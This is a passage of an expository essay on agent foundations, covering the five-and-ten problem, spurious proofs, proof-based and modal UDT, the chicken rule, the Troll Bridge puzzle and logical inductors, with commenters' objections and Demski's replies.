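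Suppose the agent tests 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10, PA would also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The agent would then record 0 for the $10, since it tests 0 first, and 5 for the $5, so it would leave the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA because the search order is part of the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent leaves the $10, and the agent does leave it.

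With two actions, an agent that settles ties in favour of the $10 takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. With more actions, Benson-Tilsen's theorem can still be used to work out what the agent does from two lists of numbers, the true payoffs and the payoffs tested first.

A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs needs an order that is safe for any payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that essentially the only such order begins, for every action, with the best possible payoff (or with a made-up payoff better than all of them). He compares this to "playing chicken with the universe", an explicit instruction to take any action that the agent can prove it won't take.

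### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein build this order into *proof-based UDT*. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal to choose by asking what follows if one's own algorithm has a given output. In the proof-based version, "what follows" means what PA can prove. The procedure takes a description of the environment E() and a description of an agent A():

```
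UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o": return a
    return the first action on the list
```

The agent makes its own decisions by running UDT on its own description, so A() is the program UDT(E, A). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

In the five-and-ten problem, E() is U() and the outcomes, in order, are 10 and 5. Suppose the procedure tries the $5 bill first. It checks whether PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". If PA did, the agent would immediately return 5, U() would return 5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, it does not prove this statement. The procedure then tries the $10 bill, finds the easy proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and returns 10.

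In the first question, "A() = 5 → U() = 10" is equivalent to "A() does not return 5", because U() never returns 10 when A() returns 5. The agent therefore takes the $5 if and only if PA proves that it does not take it. This gives the statement that the agent leaves the $5 the same form as Gödel's sentence, which states its own unprovability. The statement is true, but PA can't prove it, so the agent can't use it to prove nonsense about the $5.

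The general argument is similar. Suppose PA refutes some action *a*, meaning that it proves A() ≠ *a*. By explosion, it then also proves that *a* leads to the best outcome. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, so it will return *a* unless it has already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't return *a*, since PA proved that it doesn't. So either the agent really gets the best outcome on the list, or PA refutes none of its actions and every proof it finds is genuine. Soares and Fallenstein, following Benson-Tilsen, base this argument on PA's consistency, but in general it needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. Slepnev (2011) made the same mistake in a similar argument in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and corrected it when a reader objected.

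Some spurious proofs can survive this method. Suppose the procedure tries the $10 bill first, finds its proof at the first attempt and stops. PA can verify this, so it proves that A() returns 10, and therefore also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". The proof of that implication is spurious, but the agent has already taken the $10. A comment under Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* uses this example to correct the post's original claim that the method leaves no spurious proofs.

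It is therefore hard to get a value for the untaken bill from this procedure. With the outcomes listed in one order, the agent never considers what the $5 is worth, and PA would prove any value for it. Suppose instead that the list begins with an outcome that nobody can reach, say 1,000. "A() = *a* → U() = 1,000" is then provable only if PA proves that the agent won't take *a*. In that case the agent would take *a* or another action that PA proves it won't take, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore doesn't rule out taking either bill, and it proves exactly one payoff for each, 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10. Both values, including that of the bill the agent does not take, are defined, non-trivial and reasonable, because the unreachable outcome keeps PA from proving which bill the agent will take.

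### Judging other programs

This protection works only when the procedure evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. They ask proof-based UDT for the best action available to a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure tries Med before High, it reports that Med is best.

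The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the procedure is used to decide what a program that always returns 10 should do, and it tries the $5 first. PA proves that the program doesn't return 5, and therefore that if it returns 5, it gets $10. The procedure then recommends taking the $5, although the program already takes the $10.

In both cases PA refutes an action, and this causes no problem for PA because the constant program's output doesn't depend on the proof. But when UDT judges itself, it would be inclined to take a refuted action. Slepnev had already warned in 2010 that his approach explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent using it to reason about a different agent "will fail miserably".

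Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling, and reasonably so. If "A() = *a* → E() = *o*" captured what would happen if A() returned *a*, it should not matter whose program A() is. UDT seems to offer a rule for acting well on material implications more than an account of what would follow from an impossibility. Another comment under Slepnev's modal post objects to his term "logical causality" on similar grounds, because the term suggests that the method can answer questions such as "what if π were 3?", but the method deals only with the agent's own actions.

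### What the agent would do, worked out in provability logic

No one could run proof-based UDT, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs to conclude that PA does not prove a sentence. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops if and only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out what is provable. They accept this because they want to define the best choice, and their definition need not be practical.

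Slepnev moved to an oracle in 2011 because his 2010 agent needed a maximum proof length, and nothing about the problem determines what that maximum should be. Removing the limit and stopping at the first proof found is no better, since that proof might be silly. An oracle let him define optimality relative to a formal system, so that the agent takes whichever action the system proves to be optimal, if there is one.

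The oracle also turns out to be dispensable for working out what such an agent does, at least in simple problems. *Provability logic* is a small formal language with "and", "or", "not" and the box □, read as "PA proves that". Slepnev's modal post starts with a single statement *A* (the action) and a single statement *O* (the good outcome), and defines *A* by

$$A\;\leftrightarrow\;\Box(A\rightarrow O)$$

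*A* is true exactly when PA proves that *A* would bring about *O*. If *O* is defined as *A* itself, then □(*A* → *A*) is trivially true, so *A* and *O* are both true. If *O* is defined as "not *A*", Löb's theorem shows that *A* is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false, so *A* is false and *O* is again true. Among the cases Slepnev lists, *O* is false only when he defines it as false.

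A formula like this defines *A* in terms of itself, which usually risks paradox. A theorem of provability logic rules this out if *A* appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes. There is then an equivalent formula that does not mention *A*, and a computer can find it. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses this theorem to translate agents with oracles into formulas. In the five-and-ten problem, let *A* stand for "the agent takes the $10" and *U* for "the payoff is 10". An agent that tests the $10 first has *A* ↔ □(*A* → *U*), and the environment has *U* ↔ *A*. Substituting the second into the first gives *A* ↔ □(*A* → *A*), so the agent takes the $10. Fallenstein believes that an ordinary program can always decide whether such formulas are true, and can therefore compute what the agent with the impossible oracle would do.

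A comment on Slepnev's post defines an agent and a problem in the same framework. The agent's formulas may mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes, because the agent has to reason about its environment. The environment's formulas have no such restriction, because the environment can run the agent to determine what it does.

### What the guarantees cover

The version of UDT written in provability logic is known as *modal UDT*, and it comes with two guarantees.

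Slepnev's post gives the simpler result, which covers problems in which PA proves, for every action, that it leads to some outcome. On these problems, modal UDT does at least as well as the best outcome that PA proves for any action. Suppose PA proves that action *a* leads to outcome *o*. The agent searches outcomes from best to worst, so it stops either at *a* and *o* or at an earlier pair whose outcome is at least as good. It then takes the action in that pair. Since PA is sound and has proved that this action leads to the paired outcome, the agent gets that outcome. Spurious proofs don't undermine the result, because if the agent acted on one, the statement proved would be true.

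The other guarantee covers every *provably extensional* problem, even if PA can't prove what the actions lead to. A problem is provably extensional if provability logic can show that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ added as an axiom, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

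This result is weaker than it seems, because in the proof φ is simply the full table of which action leads to which outcome. The theorem therefore shows that modal UDT uses the right information properly if somebody supplies it. That is still useful to know, since Demski and Garrabrant's agent had all the information and took the $5 anyway. But the theorem does not show how an agent could find φ, and no single φ works for every problem. For any version of modal UDT, one can write an "evil" problem that computes which action that version takes and gives a poor outcome to every agent who takes it. The problem treats all agents alike, so it is provably extensional, but the version it was written for does badly on it while others do well.

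Problems in which the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent fall outside both guarantees. One example is a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the $10 bill pays 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that does take the $10, and every such agent gets 10. Modal UDT still takes the $5. Suppose it tests the $10 first. To take the $10, it needs a proof that doing so yields 10. But PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the agent's first test would succeed and it would take the $10, but the bill would pay 0. PA therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields 10. The agent does find a proof that taking the $5 yields 5, so it takes the $5.

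The same difficulty can arise without such a contrived rule. Soares and Fallenstein expect it wherever other agents try to predict UDT by searching for proofs about what it will do. The Troll Bridge puzzle similarly depends on an agent's inability to rule out that its own reasoning is inconsistent.

Chance is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose the agent must choose between the $5 bill and an envelope that is equally likely to hold $0 or $12, an expected payoff of $6. PA proves neither that taking the envelope yields $12 nor that it yields $0, so proof-based UDT finds a proof only for the $5 and takes that. This is easy to fix if the probabilities are known exactly. A comment under Slepnev's modal post suggests letting the outcomes stand for expected payoffs, since PA can prove that the envelope's is $6. For harder cases, the same comment proposes looking for proofs that an action's expected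 payoff is at least some amount.

Even then, the agent needs exact probabilities and a proof about them. Soares and Fallenstein would like a version of UDT that computes the expected utility of the environment given the logical fact that A() = *a*, without proving any particular outcome. When A() does not return *a*, that "fact" has probability zero, and the agent must again divide by zero. They suspect that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would help, but are not sure that a satisfactory general method for such suppositions exists.

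## Stopping the agent from proving what it will do

Spurious values usually arise when PA proves that the agent will not take some action, because any payoff for that action then follows. Under the *chicken rule*, the agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take. Nesov came up with the rule, and in a comment under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he recalls how he put it in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The rule is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

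Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle, and it applies the rule before anything else:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take either that action or an earlier one on its list that PA had also ruled out. Either way, PA would have proved something false about the agent. So if PA is sound, it never rules out an action, and the agent always gets past the first loop.

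If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent does not take the first action on the list. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so if PA proved this, it would also prove that such a proof exists. From the agent's code, PA would then prove that the agent does take the action, which is a contradiction. For an action further down the list, the same steps show only that PA would prove its own inconsistency. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so the argument needs a stronger assumption, such as that PA is sound.

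No action can now get its value from explosion. If PA proved two different payoffs for an action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action, and PA does not prove this about any action. In the five-and-ten problem, PA therefore proves a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill, a payoff of 10 for the $10 bill, and no other payoff for either, so the agent takes the $10 bill.

The rule also breaks the Löbian argument for taking the $5. That argument depended on PA proving that a certain statement *P*, which puts the value of the $10 bill at 0, would be true if it were provable. But U() is defined to return 10 when the agent takes the $10 bill, so a proof of *P* would yield a proof that the agent doesn't take it. An agent that checks the $10 bill first would then take it and get $10, making *P* false. So PA can no longer prove that *P* would be true if provable, and Löb's theorem does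 not apply.

An agent without an oracle can use the rule with a limit on proof length. PA can then refute taking the $5 by tracing the program's full run to its output of 10, but that proof is too long for the agent to find. The search for refutations has to allow somewhat longer proofs than the search for payoffs. Otherwise the agent could prove two different payoffs for one action but be unable to combine those proofs into a refutation within the limit.

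### When the agent needs no separate rule

Proof-based UDT has no first loop because it searches from the best outcome down, which already makes it tend to take any action that PA proves it won't take. Slepnev's agent needs an explicit rule to take such actions because it accepts the first payoff it finds for each action, and without the rule it could find a spurious proof first.

The explicit rule still has the advantage of protecting the value of the action the agent rejects. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that modal UDT can lack usable counterfactuals about an action because it has no explicit chicken step. Modal UDT may stop once it proves that taking the $10 bill pays 10, and PA can then prove that the agent does not take the $5. With the explicit rule, PA cannot prove that the agent leaves either bill, so each action keeps exactly one value whatever the order of search.

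### Ignorance by design

The rule keeps the agent from foreseeing its own choice. Slepnev sees this as an attraction because the universe is still deterministic and the agent is still part of it, but the formal system cannot prove the fact that determines the choice. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution" because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also doubts that such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code.

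His complaint bears directly on the original puzzle of what an untaken action is worth to an agent that knows its choice. The chicken rule ensures that the agent never knows its choice. Yet a person who knows she will take the $10 can still say what the $5 is worth, and the rule doesn't explain how.

A comment under Slepnev's post presents the rule as a useful way to construct counterfactual worlds. For every action *a*, adding "A() = *a*" to PA gives a consistent theory that describes what the world would be like if the agent took *a*. A more critical follow-up says that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would give the same result. But that would require finding every place where the agent occurs in the world, which was most of the original problem.

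The theories also have a strange feature. Suppose the agent in fact takes the $10, and add "A() = 5" to PA. In the resulting theory, why does the agent take the $5? Comparing the payoffs would have led it to the $10, so the only remaining explanation in its code is the chicken rule, which applies only if PA has refuted taking the $5. PA therefore proves

$$A()=5\;\rightarrow\;\Box(A()\neq 5)$$

Supposing that the agent takes the $5 means supposing that PA has proved a falsehood. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because taking the $5 bill yields 5 either way, but it matters in problems where the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic is sound.

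### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat found an example of this kind, and Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and go through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion. The payoffs are:

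```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross:                        return 10
    return 0
```

If PA is consistent, as nearly everybody believes, a program that crosses without thinking gets 10.

The agent here is proof-based UDT. It tries the payoffs from best to worst, tests crossing before staying at each payoff, and stays if it finds no proof at all. Let *B* be the statement "if the agent crosses, U() returns −10". PA can carry out the following reasoning:

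1. Suppose PA proves *B*.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. PA easily proves that staying pays 0, so the agent's search never gets as far as −10. It can only have crossed because PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
4. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. By explosion, PA also proves that crossing pays 10. The agent crosses whenever PA proves this, and PA can verify that from the agent's code, so PA proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
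6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, U() returns −10. That is *B*. So if PA proves *B*, then *B* is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *B*.

The agent therefore has a proof that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields more, so it stays and gets 0.

The order of the suppositions matters. A commenter points out that the proof in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. We avoid this problem if we first suppose that *B* is provable, as above, and then that the agent crosses, because the second assumption has become part of *B* by the time we apply Löb's theorem.

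Crossing now has a defined, non-trivial value, since PA proves a payoff of −10 and no other. But crossing would really yield 20 more than that. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one might expect it to be unsure. He does not object to its staying, given that it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent.

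The commenter who noticed the problem with Löb's theorem had earlier suspected that the result depends on a detail of the program, because the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds nothing better. Demski replies that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. The troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default, and Demski believes that a similar proof then goes through, though he has not checked it in detail.

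A stronger logic helps only if the troll still tests the weaker one. If the agent searches for proofs in PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, it can prove that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. If the troll instead tests whether the enlarged theory is consistent, the agent again does not cross.

### Eisenstat's original programs

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. With its two actions relabelled as the two bills, it is the five-and-ten problem with one change, which is that the $10 bill pays out only if PA is consistent:

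```
U():
    if A() = 10:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        else:                return 0
    else: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10": return 10
    else:                               return 5
```

The agent looks for only one proof because the $5 bill certainly pays 5, and only a proof of 10 could beat that. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", and this time the argument uses Gödel's theorem directly. Let *T* be PA with the extra axiom "A() returns 10 and U() does not return 0".

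1. *T* proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise the $10 bill would have paid 0.
2. *T* proves that the agent's search succeeded, because otherwise the agent would have returned 5. So, according to *T*, PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and trace what the agent does with it. So, according to *T*, PA also proves that A() returns 10 and that U() returns 10.
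4. PA then proves the extra axiom of *T*. A consistent PA cannot also refute that axiom, so adding it to PA causes no contradiction. *T* has now proved that *T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *T* is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means that it proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".

This A() has no separate chicken step because its single test does the same job. If PA refuted taking the $10, "A() = 10 → U() = 10" would follow by explosion and the agent would take the $10. The agent would therefore take the $10 if PA were inconsistent. "PA is inconsistent" can be added to PA without contradiction, and the resulting theory proves that the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing. So PA does not also prove that the $10 bill pays something other than 0.

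Eisenstat built the example as an objection to a conjecture that would identify the true counterfactuals by the lengths of their proofs. The example still works if A() can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. PA then has a short proof that the $10 bill pays 0, and all its proofs that the bill pays 10 are too long for A() to find.

He locates the mistake in step 2, which infers from the agent's action that the search must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so the inference runs from effect back to cause. He calls it "causally backwards", valid as logic but not what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took the $10. In a causal model, one could cut the link between an action and its causes before asking what follows from the action. Eisenstat says logic does not yet have a good equivalent.

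### Agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that can weigh risks ought to do better. If it were 99 per cent confident that the bridge would hold, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than the 0 it gets for staying.

Demski tests this on an agent that gives probability zero to any statement its logic refutes. Its chicken rule is to cross if *P*(cross) = 0 and to stay if *P*(stay) = 0, so it never divides by zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, staying if the two utilities are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because *P*(cross) = 0.

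The agent still stays. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. If *P*(cross) were above zero, the agent would have valued crossing at −10 and stayed. So it must have crossed because *P*(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent is certain of it.

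The size of the payoffs hardly matters. If the explosion had a payoff of −0.000001, crossing would be the better bet unless the agent were more than about 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion. The agent would still stay, because it is certain that crossing would cause one. A positive probability of crossing makes the division possible, but the agent crosses only when something has gone wrong, just as the earlier agent expected to take the $10 only through a hardware fault.

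Benson-Tilsen had already doubted whether the chicken rule carries over to probabilities. In one framework that assigns probabilities to logical statements, a rule of taking any action with probability zero may raise that action's probability only to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary fraction.

A commenter objects that real agents do not know every consequence of their beliefs. Such an agent could cross on a 99 per cent hunch before it had found any proof that crossing is bad. Demski answers that the agent will abandon the hunch once it sees the proof, which is fairly short. The commenter replies that "provable" must then mean "provable within the agent's limits", and that Löb's theorem does not apply to a system that can prove only finitely many things. Demski points to versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but concedes that they need further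 assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

So the proof is solid for an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but less solid for a realistic one. Logical inductors set probabilities for mathematical statements through a kind of market. *Troll Bridge* also claims, without including the proof, that an agent built on logical inductors could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, and then find the Löbian argument and never cross again.

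That agent also explores, sometimes acting at random to see what happens. Demski sees random exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule. The chicken rule has the agent take an action if it can prove that it won't. Small changes lead from there to exploration: the agent takes the action if its probability is zero, then if its probability is below some small number, and finally at random with a small probability. For an exploring agent, Demski lets the troll count exploration as a dumb reason to cross. The agent can then argue that if crossing were provably bad, it would cross only by exploring or through the chicken rule, and both set off the explosion. So crossing would be bad if it were provably bad, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that it is bad.

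An agent that learns from rewards without any logical reasoning does not fail in the same way. The troll can punish it for crossing as an experiment, but if the agent starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses for that reason and gets a reward of 10 every time.

Another suggestion from the comments is that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous proof, or discard the proof and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski doubts that this would work. The agent would have to stop very early, when most of its opinions are still poor, and if it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it could not find out. If it returned to its earlier beliefs, it would repeat the same reasoning unless something changed, and that change might reveal what it was supposed to forget.

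### Whether the agent is making a mistake

On one diagnosis, the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. It stays because crossing would imply that PA is inconsistent, as though staying could keep PA consistent. A commenter answers that this gets the direction of control wrong. Someone who would jump off a roof only if he could falsely prove that jumping is wise does not control whether he is insane by deciding whether to jump. Demski agrees that the agent need not believe it has such control, but objects that it acts as if it believed this, since it picks its action by looking at what each action implies.

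Another commenter defends the idea of control over PA's consistency, arguing that PA would be inconsistent if someone using it saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, so in that sense the ball controls PA's consistency too. Demski replies that PA already proves that the ball will not do both. He finds it absurd for the agent to be certain that the bridge will collapse, especially when its only reason is, in a sense, that it believes this. He does not consider control over PA's consistency absurd in itself. Such control also cannot be the whole problem, because the variant with a troll that punishes crossing by default does not require PA to be inconsistent.

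In all these variants, the agent treats crossing as a symptom of its own unsoundness. Demski compares this to the *Smoking Lesion*, a standard example used against evidential decision theory. In the example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people inclined to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though refusing does not remove it. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge. The comparison fits because both kinds of agent evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and working out what follows.

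Evidential decision theorists often reply that a person who already feels the urge to smoke has had the bad news, and learns nothing more by smoking. This reply doesn't work in Troll Bridge because the agent would need to settle whether its logic is sound before it considers crossing, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against similar criticisms elsewhere, but says that those defences do not work against Troll Bridge.

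It is less clear whether an agent is wrong to treat its own action as a sign of a flaw in itself. Demski imagines a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should leave the queen alone. A commenter responds that if her skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move is a good reason to expect more foolish moves. Demski agrees, but maintains that the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after it. He finds it arguable whether the proof-based agent's reasoning is circular, but he thinks the probabilistic agent's reasoning plainly is, because that agent had no other reason to think that crossing was foolish.

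A third reading is that the inference is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent making the choice. Somebody who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski accepts this as a statement of the problem. It is not yet a solution, because nobody has said how to separate what an action causes from everything else it implies when both the action and the payoff are outputs of fixed programs.

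A ban on reasoning from an action back to its causes might also rule out good arguments. A commenter proposes a bridge that is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. An agent could argue, "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe, so I should cross." But the bridge's safety already follows from Löb's theorem, without any mention of what the agent does, so the ban would not stop the agent from concluding that it should cross.

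The agent's defenders say that staying is correct. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. That would require a proof that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Everything the agent believes about itself is true, since a program with this code would cross only if PA were inconsistent. Supporters of proof-based decision theory add that the problem is unfair to such agents. Demski thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think that it controls what PA proves.

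The defence is good for an agent that acts only on proof, since such an agent could not have justified crossing. It is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk, and the troll would have let it pass. This agent refuses to cross, even when the possible loss is negligible, because of a belief about crossing that it would find to be false if it crossed. The spurious counterfactuals that the chicken rule was meant to remove have the same defect.

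Simply dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. He also argues that any agent will refuse to cross if its expectations about its actions must agree with everything it can prove. His later proposal gives up that requirement, so an agent with long experience of safe crossings can still expect the next one to be safe.

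## Probabilities for unsettled facts about one's own code

The chicken rule deliberately keeps an agent from knowing its own choice, but most agents don't know their choice simply because they haven't finished reasoning. The code of A() may already determine that A() returns 5, but an agent that hasn't worked this out can treat both outputs as possible and give each a probability. If both probabilities are above zero, Jeffrey's formula, which divides by the probability of an action, is defined for both actions.

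Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about what its own code returns. Under its rules, if *X* implies *Y*, then *P*(*X*) cannot be higher than *P*(*Y*). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the consequence with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose that digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of π. The same applies to "A() returns 5", which is also a truth of arithmetic. The rules of probability thus require *logical omniscience*, meaning certainty about every logical and mathematical truth. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

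Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt by imagining a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows what program it runs may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss she did not see. She can settle that doubt only by finding out how the coin landed. She may also be unsure because the program calculates a distant digit of π and she has not done the calculation. She can settle that doubt by thinking, without any new observation. Probability theory handles doubt about the coin well but cannot represent doubt about the digit.

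Several people have proposed repairs that enforce the rule only after the reasoner has proved that *X* implies *Y*. These repairs permit doubt about A(), but they don't help the reasoner decide how much doubt to have before it finds the proof, and an agent choosing between two bills has to act before then.

### Prices for sentences

A traditional argument for the rules of probability holds that a rational reasoner's beliefs never expose it to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the reasoner considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. This standard is too demanding for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can win just by knowing a mathematical fact that the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting framework but restrict which bookmakers the reasoner must guard against.

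On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents for "A() returns 10" expresses a 30 per cent degree of belief. Over time, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established sentences. On day *n*, the list might hold every theorem that has a PA proof of at most *n* characters.

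The bookmakers are *traders*, programs that each day produce a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. A trader counts as efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

To define when a trader beats the reasoner, we need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning "true" or "false" to sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the prover's list so far. Each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader *exploits* the prices if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

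If A() returns 5, an assignment that makes "A() returns 10" true describes something impossible. The definition still counts this assignment until the prover's list excludes it, because a reasoner with limited time cannot tell which assignments are impossible. The definition therefore covers an agent that has not yet derived its own output.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day, since each share bought after the prover had established the sentence would bring a sure profit of 50 cents. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A() returns 5" costs 40 cents and "A() returns 10" costs 30 cents, one share of each costs 70 cents in total, and one of them must pay a dollar.

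Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm adds traders from a list of all efficient traders, keeps each trader within a budget, and gives those further down the list less weight. It then searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whether the sentences turn out true or false.

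Such prices exist because traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. This matters for an agent whose code refers to its own beliefs, such as one that takes the $10 on day *n* exactly when the price of "I take the $10 on day *n*" is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy; if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there would be no stable price. Continuous orders ensure that there is one, and it converges to 80 cents over a long series of such days. Proof-based agents needed careful design to reason about themselves without going wrong, whereas a logical inductor can assign a sensible probability even when the agent acts against the prediction.

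### What the prices get right before proof

The main results in *Logical Induction* concern the probabilities a reasoner gives to sentences before they are proved. A reasoner that gave every sentence probability 0 until it was proved, and 1 afterward, would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would be useless to an agent that has to act before a proof is found.

The most important of these, *provability induction*, says that ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as *n* grows for any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can write down, even if the proofs are enormously long. If the prover needs 2ⁿ days to reach φₙ, the inductor still assigns φₙ a probability close to 1 by day *n*, once *n* is large. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying a share in some φₙ when its price was too low, waiting for the proof and collecting the dollar. Garrabrant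 and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's next claim without a proof after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

Where an inductor can find no pattern in a sequence of sentences, its probabilities converge to how often such sentences are true. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the probability it gives to "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10 for those digits. Its probabilities also come to respect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still open. For example, if an agent must take one of two bills, its probabilities for the two actions add up to nearly 1 before it knows which it will take.

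A logical inductor based on PA also assigns a probability to the consistency of PA, which caused problems for the proof-based agents. For any computable function *f*, it comes to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to *f*(*n*) symbols. Its probability that PA has no contradiction of any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem does not guarantee that this value is high.

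All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money from a single day's mistakes. The definition also sets no limit on how long the inductor can take to notice a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. For the five-and-ten problem, the theory guarantees nothing about one agent facing one table, since it applies only to an endless series of agents and tables, with one choice a day.

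The series also shows that the agent's ignorance is temporary. If the agents take the $5 every day, the statements "the agent takes the $5 on day *n*" form a sequence of theorems that are easy to write down. By provability induction, the probability assigned to them approaches 1. The agent becomes almost certain of what it will do while it is still deciding, and the probability it assigns to taking the $10 falls towards zero.

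### Bets that nobody has to settle

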